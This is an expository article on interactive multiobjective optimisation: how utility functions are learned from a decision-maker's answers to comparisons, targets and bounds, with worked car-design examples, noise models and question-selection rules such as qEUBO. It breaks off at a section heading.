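# Learning a decision-maker's utility function in interactive multiobjective optimisation

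## Choosing among solutions that trade one goal for another

Multiobjective optimisation is the search for good solutions to a problem whose goals conflict. For example, an investor wants a high return and little risk, and an engineer wants a bridge that is both light and stiff. Usually no solution scores best on every goal. Mathematics can rule out some solutions, but someone has to say which of the remaining compromises they want. Interactive methods ask that person questions during the search. Most of them use the answers to learn a utility function, a formula that turns a solution's scores into a single number.

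Suppose an engineering team has five car designs and scores each from 0 to 1 on three objectives, where higher is always better.

| Design | Lightness | Safety | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The team can drop E because B is lighter, more comfortable and just as safe. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. None of the other four solutions dominates another. A is the lightest, C the safest and D the most comfortable. B is not the best on any objective, but it is safer than A and lighter than C. The scores of the undominated solutions form the Pareto front. Here the front is four points, but with infinitely many possible designs it is typically a curve for two objectives or a surface for three.

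The decision-maker is the person whose preferences determine which attainable solution is best, called the most preferred solution. This solution lies on the Pareto front as long as the decision-maker always wants more of each objective, other things equal, but the front alone doesn't show which of its solutions they prefer. Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, give the example of COVID-19 policy, where governments had to weigh deaths against economic and social harm: Sweden kept its restrictions relatively light, while the Netherlands imposed lockdowns and a curfew.

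### Value functions and utility functions

*Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) defines a value function as an assignment of numbers to outcomes in which one outcome gets at least as high a number as another exactly when the decision-maker likes it at least as much. Suppose the decision-maker likes B best, then C, then A. Assigning 1 to B, 0.5 to C and 0 to A gives a value function, and so does assigning the squares of those numbers, which are 1, 0.25 and 0.

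The two sets of numbers can rank options differently when an outcome is uncertain. Suppose the firm can either build C for certain or try a new production process that yields B with probability 0.4 and A otherwise. On the first set of numbers, the gamble has an expected value of 0.4, less than the 0.5 for C. On the second, it is still 0.4, but C is worth only 0.25, so the gamble ranks higher. Ranking gambles correctly requires a utility function in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's strict sense, meaning a function whose expected value is higher for the gamble the decision-maker prefers.

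One way to find the utility of C is the standard gamble, which *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes. This method assigns a utility of 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. It then varies the probability p of getting the best outcome rather than the worst until the decision-maker is indifferent between that gamble and having C for certain. The utility of C is p. A decision-maker who is indifferent at p = 0.7 would turn down the new production process.

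*Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* explains that a value function is enough when every option has one certain outcome, and that a utility function in the strict sense is needed only under uncertainty. In *The Use of Utility in Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Lewis (1980) called the failure to distinguish the two a frequent source of confusion. Research on interactive optimisation uses the terms more loosely; Quadt and colleagues, for instance, write "value or utility function" for a single function. This does little harm while the questions concern designs with known scores, where "utility function" means a function that is higher for what the decision-maker prefers.

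### The weighted sum and the Chebyshev function

The simplest utility function is the weighted sum:

U = w₁ × lightness + w₂ × safety + w₃ × comfort

with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. It fixes one rate of exchange for good. If lightness has twice the weight of comfort, then 0.1 of lightness is always worth 0.2 of comfort, however light the car already is. Real buyers are rarely like that. Emmerich and Deutz (2024), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, describe a car buyer for whom extra speed beyond about 180 km/h adds almost nothing, since there are few chances to use it.

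A worse problem is that no choice of weights puts B, the car our decision-maker wants, first. With equal weights, A, C and D all score 0.533 and B scores 0.5. Other weights don't help, because the point halfway between A and C is (0.55, 0.55, 0.5), which dominates B. No car has those scores, but for any weights the total at that point is the average of the totals for A and C. So if lightness or safety carries any weight, at least one of A and C beats B. If all the weight is on comfort, D beats B by 0.9 to 0.5.

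The weighted Chebyshev function (many papers spell it Tchebycheff) looks at shortfalls instead of totals. It takes how far each score falls short of an ideal, here 1, multiplies by the weight, and counts only the largest result:

U = 1 − the largest of w₁ × (1 − lightness), w₂ × (1 − safety), w₃ × (1 − comfort)

These weights need not add up to 1, because only their ratios affect the ranking. With all three set to 1, the function equals the car's worst score. B ranks first with 0.5, followed by E with 0.4, D with 0.3, and A and C with 0.2 each.

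Other weights select the other cars on the front. To select a particular car, each weight is set to 1 divided by that car's shortfall on the objective. For A the shortfalls are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5, so the weights are 10, 1.25 and 2, and each of A's weighted shortfalls is exactly 1. Another car could only do better if all three of its weighted shortfalls were below 1, but it would then be better than A on every objective, and A would not be on the front. Emmerich and Deutz state the general result that each point of the Pareto front can be reached with some choice of weights. They also note that the function can tie a dominated solution with the one that dominates it. For example, under equal weights, a car with scores of (0.5, 0.8, 0.8) would get the same 0.5 as B. The usual fix is to add a tiny multiple of the sum of the scores, which breaks the tie in favour of the dominating solution.

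A front with a dent in it, such as the one where B sits, is non-convex. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, measured the effect on two smooth curves, using two criteria that run from 0 to 1, where lower is better. On the non-convex curve, the balanced compromise scores about 0.562 on each criterion, so its equally weighted total is also about 0.562. Either end of the curve scores 0 on one criterion and 1 on the other, for a total of 0.5, so the weighted sum prefers the ends. Across 99 weights, it returned only those two points, while the Chebyshev-type function returned points along almost the whole curve.

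Frommann's second curve is convex, and there the weighted sum does reach points between the ends. But because of the curve's slope, any weight below 0.25 or above about 0.73, roughly half of all possible weights, still selects an end. A decision-maker who sets a weight of 0.8, wanting mostly one goal but some of the other, therefore gets only the first.

In *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) found dented fronts in structural engineering problems where a program decides where to place material to trade off volume, flexibility and peak stress. The front consists of segments from different families of designs, and it can have dents or gaps where it switches from one family to another. The front for a car body would plausibly have the same features where the designs switch from steel to aluminium.

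### Asking before, after or during the search

A formula that can reach the right solution still needs the right weights, and these have to come from the decision-maker at some point.

Asking for preferences before the search takes the least computation, since the problem becomes an ordinary single-objective one. But the decision-maker must commit before seeing what is attainable. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes this from the perspective of a food-delivery company: staff express their preferences in everyday language, the solver needs exact numbers, and the effect of a weight depends on the units and scale of each objective. People end up rerunning a computationally demanding model with adjusted weights, and may still not get what they had in mind.

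When the decision-maker is asked afterwards, the algorithm maps the whole front first, and the decision-maker picks from real solutions without having to guess a formula in advance. This approach is hard to improve on when there are two objectives and the simulation is fast, but the work grows exponentially with the number of objectives. One standard method, which Emmerich and Deutz describe, optimises one objective while stepping limits on all the others through a grid. With ten steps per limit, that means 10 runs for two objectives and 10,000 for five. The decision-maker then has to look through the results. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) addresses this last step by pruning the front to a small representative subset. This leaves the decision-maker fewer solutions to review, but it saves no computing because the pruning happens after the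 front is complete.

Asking the decision-maker questions during the search concentrates the computing on the part of the front that matters to them. They also learn what is possible as they go and can change their mind. But answering takes time, and early answers may steer the search slightly wrong. This risk showed up when Quadt and colleagues compared three interactive algorithms with a plain search that asks nothing, using simulated decision-makers (programs that answer from a hidden utility function). On problems with four objectives, the best solution in the final population was worse than the plain search's best for all three, by 7% for one algorithm and by 76% and 131% for the others. However, the average solution in the population was 41% to 48% better than the plain search's average. A human using the plain search would also have to find the good solution in a population of 96. These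 results suggest that interaction produces a shortlist of mostly good solutions, at some risk of losing the best one.

### The interactive loop

The details vary between algorithms, but a typical run goes like this:

1. Search for a while without any preferences, to get a rough picture of the front.
2. Show the decision-maker some solutions and ask a question, often simply which of two they prefer.
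3. Fit a preference model, meaning a family of functions, rules or regions, to the answers so far.
4. Resume the search, now favouring solutions that the model rates highly, so that it closes in on a region of interest: the part of the front where the model places the most preferred solution.
5. Return to step 2, until the decision-maker is satisfied or the budget of questions runs out.

In their experiments, Quadt and colleagues ask four rounds of questions, with as many questions in each round as there are objectives, and run 100 generations of search after each round.

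The search runs in generations because it is usually an evolutionary algorithm. Many interactive methods build on NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm from 2002. It holds a population of fixed size, say 100 designs. In each generation it draws pairs of designs at random, takes the better-ranked of each pair as a parent, and recombines and randomly alters the parents to make 100 offspring. It then selects 100 of the combined 200 designs to keep. To do this, NSGA-II first sorts them into layers. The first layer holds every design that no other dominates, the second holds those that nothing dominates once the first layer is set aside, and so on. NSGA-II keeps whole layers, in order, until one no longer fits. From that layer it keeps the designs with the largest crowding distance, which is the gap between a design's nearest neighbours on either side, averaged over the objectives. A design at either end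 of the range on any objective has no neighbour on one side, so its distance counts as infinite.

If this procedure can keep only three of the five cars, it must choose them from the first layer, which is A, B, C and D. A, C and D each have the top score on some objective, so it keeps them and drops B. That makes sense for an algorithm meant to cover the whole front, but it discards the one car our decision-maker wanted. Quadt and colleagues therefore add a step between the two sorts. Within a layer, the algorithm first keeps the designs that the preference model rates higher, and it uses crowding distance only to settle any choices that remain. If the model has correctly learned to rate B highest, B survives.

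They also ran the loop on a realistic car design problem with three objectives to minimise: weight, deceleration in a crash, and how far the crash pushes into the cabin. After 12 pairwise comparisons by a simulated decision-maker, the search had narrowed to cars between about 1,676 and 1,680 kg, close to the most preferred solution. The learned model favoured cars above 1,676 kg, even though the decision-maker did not value weight itself, because heavier cars on this front have lower deceleration or less intrusion into the cabin. A model that learns only from solutions near the front can confuse what the decision-maker wants with what is attainable.

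Most experiments use artificial test problems. The ZDT problems have two objectives and Pareto fronts that may be convex, concave or broken into pieces. The DTLZ set extends to more objectives, and the WFG set makes the search harder, for example with variables that an algorithm cannot optimise one at a time. Researchers know the true Pareto fronts of these problems, so with a simulated decision-maker they can work out the most preferred solution and measure how far an algorithm falls short of it.

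## The questions put to the decision-maker and what each answer reveals

Besides asking which of two solutions a decision-maker prefers, researchers since the early 1970s have asked for targets, limits, rankings, choices between gambles, and exchange rates between objectives. Some answers give an equation that the utility function must satisfy. Others only rule some functions out, and a few serve more as instructions for the next search. Answers that narrow down the utility function more are usually harder to give.

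### Local trade-off rates

One of the first interactive methods came from Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg (1972), in *An Interactive Approach for Multi-Criterion Optimization*, who applied it to the running of an academic department. The decision-maker looks at one solution and states how much of one objective they would give up for a small gain in another. Suppose the current car is B, which scores 0.5 on everything, and the decision-maker would give up at most 0.02 of lightness for 0.01 more safety. Then, at B, safety is worth twice as much as lightness. In terms of calculus, the answer fixes the ratio of two slopes of the utility function:

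(∂U/∂safety) / (∂U/∂lightness) = 0.02 / 0.01 = 2

Adding a second rate, for comfort against lightness, determines the weights for all three objectives. If comfort and lightness are worth the same, the weights at B are 0.25 for lightness, 0.5 for safety and 0.25 for comfort.

*Unified interactive multiple objective programming* (Gardiner and Steuer, 1994) describes how the method uses these weights. It finds the solution with the highest weighted sum, which here is C with 0.625, and shows the decision-maker several evenly spaced points on the line from the current solution, B, to C. The decision-maker picks the best of these and gives new rates there. This step is needed because the rates hold only near B, and someone who would trade lightness for safety two to one at B may want better terms once the car has become much heavier. The solutions between B and C must also exist, which they do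 if the team can vary a design continuously, but not if it has only five fixed cars.

Few people know whether they would give up 0.02 of lightness or 0.03, and in every round the method needs one fewer such rate than there are objectives. A program can make this easier by proposing exchanges as yes-or-no questions and adjusting them until the decision-maker is indifferent.

### Pairwise comparisons

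Zionts and Wallenius (1976), in *An Interactive Programming Method for Solving the Multiple Criteria Problem*, asked the decision-maker only yes-or-no questions about trade-offs. A decision-maker who accepts a trade-off prefers the result to what they had before, so each answer is in effect a pairwise comparison. In the basic version of the method, the utility function is a weighted sum, and each answer rules out some of the possible weights.

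With two objectives, suppose U = w × lightness + (1 − w) × safety, where w could initially be anything from 0 to 1. The first question compares A, which scores (0.9, 0.2), with C, which scores (0.2, 0.9). A is worth 0.2 + 0.7w and C is worth 0.9 − 0.7w, so a decision-maker who prefers A must have w above 0.5. The second question compares A with a new car F, which scores (0.7, 0.5) and is worth 0.5 + 0.2w. If they prefer F, then 0.5 + 0.2w is more than 0.2 + 0.7w, so w is below 0.6. The two answers have narrowed the range of w from 0–1 to 0.5–0.6.

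The second answer was lucky, since a preference for A would have left the wider range 0.6–1. A question that splits the remaining range in the middle halves it whatever the answer, so ten such questions would locate w to within about 0.001. More objectives require more questions because there are more weights to find. But the algorithm can often stop well before it has determined the weights exactly. F beats both A and C for every w between 0.5 and 0.6, so the search is over if those are the only three cars.

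All of this assumes that the weighted sum is the right formula. The decision-maker from the previous section likes B best of the original cars. Preferring B to A means that 0.5 is more than 0.2 + 0.7w, so w is below 0.43. Preferring B to C means that 0.5 is more than 0.9 − 0.7w, so w is above 0.57. No weight satisfies both, even though the answers are reasonable. *Interactive multicriteria linear programming* describes the same problem in Zionts and Wallenius's method. When the true utility function is curved, the constraints on the weights start to contradict each other, and the algorithm has to drop some of them.

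A related question shows a single solution and asks whether it is acceptable. *IMO3* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) takes this question from industry, where a team typically tests a new version of a system and adopts it if it improves on the current one. A yes means that the solution has higher utility than some benchmark the decision-maker has in mind. The question is easy to answer, but the algorithm has to assume that the benchmark does not change.

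### Rankings and choices from a set

Ranking four cars reveals which car the decision-maker prefers in each of the six pairs. Picking only the best reveals this for the three pairs that include the winner, but not how the other three cars compare.

In the Tchebycheff procedure, which Ralph Steuer and Eng-Ung Choo published in 1983, the decision-maker picks one solution from a set. As Gardiner and Steuer describe it, the set is a well-spaced sample of solutions, each the best under different Chebyshev weights. The algorithm then works out the weights that select the chosen solution and draws the next sample from a narrower range of weights around those. If the decision-maker picks B, whose shortfalls are all equal, the new range is centred on weights of one third each.

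The set can even be a continuous curve. In *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy*, Yang, Rehn and colleagues (2025) study machine learning models that lose accuracy as they protect the privacy of their training data more strongly. They show the decision-maker a hypothetical curve of accuracy against privacy and ask for the best point on it. They assume a Chebyshev-type utility function, the smaller of accuracy/w₁ and privacy/w₂. On a falling curve, this is highest where the two ratios are equal, so a decision-maker who picks the point (0.6, 0.3) reveals that w₁ is twice w₂. One exact answer fixes both weights, whereas a comparison would only narrow their range. In experiments on six datasets, the method needed fewer interactions than the alternatives.

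*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) measured how long different answers take. The 21 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk (a marketplace for small online tasks), also rated each type of question from 1 to 5.

| Type of question | Seconds per answer | Mental effort | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
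| Pairwise comparison | 2.8 | 2.75 | 3.20 |
| Full ranking | 11.5 | 2.25 | 2.58 |
| Ranking of the top three | 16.7 | 3.00 | 3.58 |
| Soft and hard bounds | 9.7 | 3.75 | 4.25 |

Participants took longer to rank only the top three than to rank everything, probably because they first had to decide which three to rank. Ranking everything took four times as long as making comparisons, but participants found it the least tiring, so time is a poor measure of effort.

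### Reference points and classes of objectives

Some methods let the decision-maker say directly what they want. In Andrzej Wierzbicki's reference point method, they name a target for every objective, and the algorithm looks for the solution whose worst result relative to its target is as good as possible. With targets of 0.6 for lightness, 0.6 for safety and 0.4 for comfort, B's largest shortfall is 0.1, compared with 0.3 for D and 0.4 for A and C, so the algorithm returns B. If the decision-maker doesn't like B, they change the targets.

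Ceyhan notes that targets are often easier to interpret than abstract weights. However, a target puts no firm constraint on the utility function, because two people with very different preferences could name the same target, and someone may set one just to see what solution it produces. What the decision-maker does next reveals more, because stopping at a solution in effect means choosing it over all the others they have seen.

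Another approach is to ask which objectives should change. In STEM, a method from 1971, the decision-maker names the objectives that may get worse, and by how much. In NIMBUS, by Kaisa Miettinen and Marko Mäkelä, the decision-maker assigns each objective to one of five classes: improve as far as possible, improve up to a stated level, keep as it is, allow to fall to a stated level, and change freely. No objective can improve from a point on the Pareto front unless another gets worse, so the decision-maker has to let at least one worsen.

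Suppose the decision-maker is looking at B and asks for more safety, allowing lightness to fall from 0.5 to 0.2 and keeping comfort where it is. The request shows that some gain in safety would be worth the 0.3 loss of lightness, but not how large that gain must be. C fits the request and offers 0.4 more safety. If the decision-maker looks at C and goes back to B, that gain wasn't enough. Here again, the final comparison reveals more about their utility than the request did.

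### Soft and hard bounds

Chen and colleagues' Active-MoSH system combines targets with limits. One application is brachytherapy for cervical cancer, in which doctors treat the tumour with radiation sources inside the body. A planner might aim for radiation to cover 95% of the tumour (the soft bound) and refuse any plan that covers less than 90% (the hard bound). Utility for that objective rises from 0 at the hard bound to 1 at the soft bound, then continues at a quarter of that rate, reaching 1.25 at full coverage. Below the hard bound it is minus infinity. A Chebyshev function combines the objectives.

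In each round the system shows a few Pareto-optimal plans, and the decision-maker moves one bound. Active-MoSH treats the new bound as a noisy measurement of the one the person has in mind. It also treats the move as a ranking of the displayed plans, with those closest to the new bound at the top. This ranking is doubtful, because someone who raises the minimum coverage from 90% to 92% hasn't said that they prefer 92% to 97%. It has some support, though, since plans just above the limit often expose the bladder to less radiation than plans with higher coverage.

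For the next round, the system looks for a small set of plans that includes a nearly optimal one for any weights the decision-maker might have. An add-on called C-MoSH also relaxes one limit slightly and searches just beyond it, so the decision-maker can see whether the limit rules out better plans.

Chen and colleagues first tested the system against pairwise comparisons and rankings, using simulated decision-makers. They scored each method by the utility of the best solution it had shown, as a percentage of the highest attainable utility. After they adjusted for the measured burden of each type of answer, Active-MoSH with C-MoSH reached 99% on a structural engineering problem and pairwise comparisons reached 97%, a difference within the margin of error. On a brachytherapy problem with two objectives, the scores were 99% and 77%. But the setup favoured bounds, because the simulated decision-maker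 had access to the ideal solution and moved the bounds towards it, and its hidden utility function had exactly the form that Active-MoSH assumes.

The study on Mechanical Turk avoids the first of these problems. Participants chose AI-generated magazine covers to match an assigned balance of realism and vivid colour. After two answers, those using bounds had seen better images than those using pairwise comparisons or full rankings, though both differences were borderline significant (p = 0.05). The difference from partial rankings was not significant. Participants using bounds also trusted the system more. Because the researchers assigned the goals, the study tests how well people can express a given preference, which may be easier than working out their own.

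Chen and colleagues measured confidence by how far into a session the first good image appeared, assuming that confident people stop soon after seeing one. On average, it appeared 80% of the way through with C-MoSH and 62% without it. This is weak evidence of greater confidence, because the figure would also rise if the system took longer to find a good image.

The methods differed most when an expert planned treatments for three past patients, with six objectives and 30 minutes per case. Chen and colleagues scored each plan against the one doctors had approved, where a score above 1 meant the new plan was better on average. The expert scored 1.11 with Active-MoSH and between 0.80 and 0.82 with the other methods. For one patient, Active-MoSH led to a plan with 96.0% tumour coverage and a bladder dose of 436 centigrays, better on both counts than the approved plan's 95.6% and 458. With pairwise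 comparisons, the expert struggled to beat 89.0% coverage and 556 centigrays. The test involved only one expert and three patients, but the results suggest that bounds work well for people who already think in terms of limits.

### Requests in everyday language

With ParetoChat, the decision-maker can mix all of these kinds of answer in ordinary sentences. A large language model turns each request into instructions for a conventional solver. In Ceyhan's example, a request to balance cost and delivery time becomes a weighted sum with equal weights, "somewhere around 30 minutes" becomes a reference point, and a request for something between two earlier solutions becomes a set of bounds. ParetoChat then explains the result and how it was found, so that the decision-maker can correct it.

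In the main experiment, a second language model played the decision-maker in place of a person. It wrote requests and received an exact score for every solution from a hidden value function. Ceyhan ran the experiment 30 times on each of four types of problem with each of two hidden functions: a weighted sum and a curved function that penalises large shortfalls more heavily. ParetoChat showed the simulated decision-maker an average of five to seven solutions per session, while the reference point method and NIMBUS showed between 9 and 25.

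The savings came with some loss of quality. Ceyhan measured the gap between the chosen solution and the best one as a percentage of the range from worst to best on the front. With the weighted sum and two objectives, ParetoChat's average gap was 0.8%, compared with 1.0% for NIMBUS and 2.8% for reference points. With three objectives, it was 4.2%, compared with 6.4% for NIMBUS and 1.6% for reference points. With the curved function, ParetoChat had the largest gap on all four types of problem. Telling the simulated decision-maker to continue for at least 15 rounds cut the three-objective gap from 4.2% to 1.7%, but nearly doubled the number of solutions it had to look at. Human users would not get exact scores, so they might find it harder to know what to ask for next.

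Ceyhan also tried ParetoChat on assigning orders to couriers, using past data from a food-delivery company. In one session, the user asked for the lowest possible delivery delay. ParetoChat put 80% of the weight on delay and returned a solution with a total delay of 288 minutes. When the user asked it to go lower, it returned the same solution. When asked once more, it raised the weight to 90% and got 285 minutes. The user had wanted delay to take absolute priority, but ParetoChat interpreted the request that way only when the user named the technical method for doing so. An algorithm that learns from the conversation could easily treat a misread request like this as a change of mind.

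### Gambles

The standard gamble from the previous section gives an exact utility, but the decision-maker has to find the probability at which they are indifferent. It is easier for them to choose between the gamble and the certain outcome at a fixed probability. On a scale where A is 0 and B is 1, their utility for C is above 0.6 if they prefer C for certain to a gamble with a 0.6 chance of B and a 0.4 chance of A. A few more questions of this kind can narrow the range.

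Of the question types covered here, only questions about gambles reveal a utility function in the strict sense. But the decision-maker has to weigh probabilities as well as the trade-offs between objectives, which are already hard to judge. Most interactive algorithms deal with designs whose scores are known, and don't ask about gambles.

### Allowing for noise in the answers

People make mistakes, especially when two options are nearly as good as each other. The probit model describes this by assuming that the decision-maker perceives the utility of each option with a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the option that seems better at that moment wins. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of √2 σ, so

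P(a preferred to b) = Φ((u(a) − u(b)) / (√2 σ))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Chen and colleagues simulated their pairwise answers in this way, with σ = 0.01.

If w is 0.55 and σ is 0.05 in the earlier weighted sum with two objectives, F has a utility of 0.61 and C has 0.515. Under the formula, the decision-maker then prefers F to C 91% of the time. A has a utility of 0.585, which is much closer to F's, so the decision-maker prefers F to A only 64% of the time.

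An answer therefore no longer rules out any weights. If w were 0.8, A would be clearly better than F, but the decision-maker would still choose F 8% of the time. Choosing F is about eight times as likely at w = 0.55 as at w = 0.8, so when the decision-maker chooses F, the algorithm multiplies the odds of 0.55 against 0.8 by eight. This is Bayes' rule, and applying it after every answer gives a probability for each possible utility function. Later answers can outweigh a mistaken one. The model assumes that errors are random, and a later section covers answers that conflict for other reasons.

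Many algorithms use a logistic model instead. The chance of choosing an option from a set is then

P(choose a) = exp(u(a)/λ) / (the sum of exp(u(x)/λ) over all options x in the set)

For two options, the logit model gives almost the same curve as the probit model, and it extends more easily to larger sets. The noise level λ is the gap in utility at which people choose the better of two options 73% of the time.

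### Choosing the next question

The simplest rule is to pick questions at random, but many of them will compare clearly bad solutions or have an obvious answer. Another rule pairs the current best solution, which won the previous comparison, with the solution that offers the largest expected improvement over it.

A third approach is to calculate how useful an answer would be. One version chooses the question expected to reduce uncertainty about the utility function the most. This can waste questions, because the decision-maker cares about the final solution, not the function. Once w was known to be between 0.5 and 0.6, narrowing it further would not have led to a better car, because F was the best of the three throughout that range.

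Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, start from the final solution. Suppose the algorithm can ask one more question and must then recommend something. The ideal question is the one after which the recommendation has the highest expected utility. Finding it directly is slow, since for every possible question the algorithm has to work through each answer and find the best recommendation after it. The qEUBO rule replaces this with a much simpler calculation. For a question that offers q options, it computes

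qEUBO(x₁, …, x_q) = E[max(u(x₁), …, u(x_q))]

and asks the question with the highest value. The expectation E runs over all the utility functions that are still possible, weighted by their probabilities, and the name stands for the expected utility of the best option.

For example, suppose w is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.55 or 0.9. The utilities of the three cars are:

| Car | w = 0.1 | w = 0.55 | w = 0.9 | Average |
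|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.27 | 0.585 | 0.83 | 0.562 |
| C | 0.83 | 0.515 | 0.27 | 0.538 |
| F | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.603 |

Without another question, the algorithm would recommend F, which has an expected utility of 0.603. To score the question "A or C?", it takes the higher of the two utilities in each column (0.83, 0.585 and 0.83) and averages them, which gives 0.748. "C or F?" scores 0.707 and "A or F?" scores 0.653, so qEUBO selects "A or C?", even though F currently has the highest expected utility.

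The score of 0.748 is also the decision-maker's expected utility after answering. If they choose C, w must be 0.1, and the algorithm recommends C, with a utility of 0.83. If they choose A, w is 0.55 or 0.9, and the algorithm recommends A, whose utility averages 0.708 over those two values. The decision-maker chooses A with probability 2/3, so the overall average is 0.748, and asking the question raises expected utility by 0.145.

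Astudillo and colleagues prove that without noise, the question with the highest qEUBO score is always an ideal one. After any question, the algorithm can recommend whichever option the decision-maker chose, so the final expected utility is at least the question's qEUBO score. One can also make a new question from the options the algorithm would recommend after each answer to the original. The new question's qEUBO score is at least as high as the expected utility after the original one. So no question can lead to a higher expected utility than the question with the highest qEUBO score.

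With logistic noise, the expected utility after the rule's question is at most λC below what the ideal question would achieve with perfect answers, where C solves C × exp(C) = (q − 1)/e and q is the number of options. C is about 0.28 for two options and 0.60 for four.

For two options a and b whose utilities follow a joint normal distribution, there is a formula:

E[max(u(a), u(b))] = μₐ Φ(d/s) + μ_b Φ(−d/s) + s φ(d/s)

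Here μₐ and μ_b are the expected utilities, d is μₐ − μ_b, s is the standard deviation of u(a) − u(b), and φ is the standard normal density. The score rises with μₐ, μ_b and s, so the rule favours pairs of promising options whose ranking is still uncertain.

The closest alternative to qEUBO, called qEI, counts only improvements over the current best solution. Once that solution's value is well known, including it in a question can't produce an improvement, so qEI compares other solutions with each other, without establishing whether any of them beats the current best. Astudillo and colleagues give an example in which qEI's recommendation always stays at least a fixed distance from the optimum. With qEUBO, under technical conditions that include a finite number of solutions, the expected shortfall after n questions shrinks faster than 1/n.

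They also compared the rules on six test problems with simulated answers, starting each run with some random questions and then asking 150 more. With two options per question, qEUBO did best on every problem except the design of a car cab. Offering four options instead of two led to better solutions after the same number of questions, and going from four to six helped less. The simulations don't show whether offering more options would save a person any time, since choosing among four takes longer than choosing between two.

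Careful selection of the solutions to ask about may matter less when the utility function is simple. Wang and colleagues assumed a weighted sum and decided in advance which mix of solutions to ask about, aiming to estimate the weights as precisely as possible. Adapting the mix to the answers brought no improvement. With a weighted sum, a question about any solution helps to estimate the same few weights. A more flexible model can be accurate in one part of the front and wrong in another, so it probably benefits more from questions about the solutions that might be best.

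## Independence assumptions and the formulas they justify

Five objectives with ten possible levels each give 100,000 combinations, and an unrestricted utility function needs a separate number for every one. If the function is a sum of five parts that each depend on one objective, 50 numbers are enough. A sum can describe someone's preferences only if what they want from one objective does not change with the levels of the others.

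### Preferential independence

Suppose a buyer values comfort only once a car is safe enough. They compare car G, which scores 0.7 on lightness and 0.3 on comfort, with car H, which scores 0.5 on lightness and 0.8 on comfort. If both cars score 0.2 on safety, the buyer chooses G because it is lighter. If both score 0.8 on safety, the buyer chooses H because it is more comfortable. The buyer's choice depends on the safety level even though the two cars are equally safe in each comparison.

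Let a and b be any two combinations of scores on a group of objectives, and let z be the scores on all other objectives. The group is preferentially independent of the rest if, whenever the decision-maker likes (a, z) at least as much as (b, z) for one z, they do so for every z. The objectives are mutually preferentially independent if every group of them is preferentially independent of the rest. For this buyer, the group of lightness and comfort is not preferentially independent of the other objectives.

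Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* distinguishes this condition from weak independence, which applies the test only to single objectives. A diner who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish fails even the weak test. Such failures are rare in multiobjective optimisation because the objectives are defined so that more is always better, and any algorithm that discards dominated solutions already relies on this. The car buyer passes the weak test as long as extra comfort is worth at least a little in an unsafe car, but fails the full test because it also covers trade-offs between objectives.

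Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many decision analysts blame such failures on a poor choice of objectives. A better choice can sometimes remove them. For example, if the team considers only cars above some minimum safety score, the buyer's trade-off between lightness and comfort may no longer depend on safety.

### The additive value function

With three or more objectives, a decision-maker's preferences fit an additive value function exactly when the objectives are mutually preferentially independent. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, write it as

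V = λ₁v₁(x₁) + λ₂v₂(x₂) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ)

where each vᵢ runs from 0 at the worst level of objective i to 1 at the best, and the weights λᵢ add up to 1. The theorem also needs some background conditions. The decision-maker must be able to compare any two outcomes, without going round in circles, and at least three objectives must matter to them. The objectives must vary finely enough that a change in one can exactly offset a change in another, and no gain can be infinitely more valuable than another.

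The proof measures the value of safety using a fixed gain in lightness as the unit. Suppose the unit is a gain from 0.4 to 0.5. The buyer is first asked what safety score would make a car with lightness 0.4 as good as one with lightness 0.5 and safety 0, and answers 0.1. The question is then repeated with the second car's safety raised to 0.1, and the buyer answers 0.25. Further questions give 0.45, 0.7 and 1. Each of the five steps in safety offsets the same gain in lightness, so all five are worth the same. The marginal utility function for safety is therefore 0.2 at a score of 0.1, 0.4 at 0.25, 0.6 at 0.45, 0.8 at 0.7, and 1 at 1. The method requires preferential independence because the answers would otherwise change with the car's comfort.

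With only two objectives, there is no third one for a trade-off to depend on. Preferential independence then demands little more than that higher scores are better, and the theorem needs an extra requirement, the Thomsen condition. Suppose the buyer is indifferent between cars with (lightness, safety) scores of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.7), and also between (0.4, 0.5) and (0.45, 0.4). If preferences are additive, then

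v₁(0.6) + v₂(0.4) = v₁(0.4) + v₂(0.7)
v₁(0.4) + v₂(0.5) = v₁(0.45) + v₂(0.4)

with the weights absorbed into v₁ and v₂. Adding the two lines and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves v₁(0.6) + v₂(0.5) = v₁(0.45) + v₂(0.7). So the buyer must also be indifferent between (0.6, 0.5) and (0.45, 0.7). The Thomsen condition is that this third indifference always follows from two of that pattern.

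When each objective has only a few levels, exact offsets are rare and the theorem no longer applies. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an example that translates into four choices between cars whose lightness and safety are high, medium or low:

| Preferred car (lightness, safety) | Rejected car (lightness, safety) |
|---|---|
| high, low | medium, medium |
| medium, medium | low, high |
| low, medium | medium, low |
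| medium, high | high, medium |

These choices are compatible with preferential independence, but no additive function fits them. If utility were additive, the first two choices would imply that (high, low) beats (low, high), but adding the inequalities from the last two and cancelling common terms would imply the opposite. Each comparison gives a linear inequality in the unknown marginal utilities, so linear programming can detect such contradictions in any set of comparisons by testing whether all the inequalities have a common solution.

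### Additive does not mean linear

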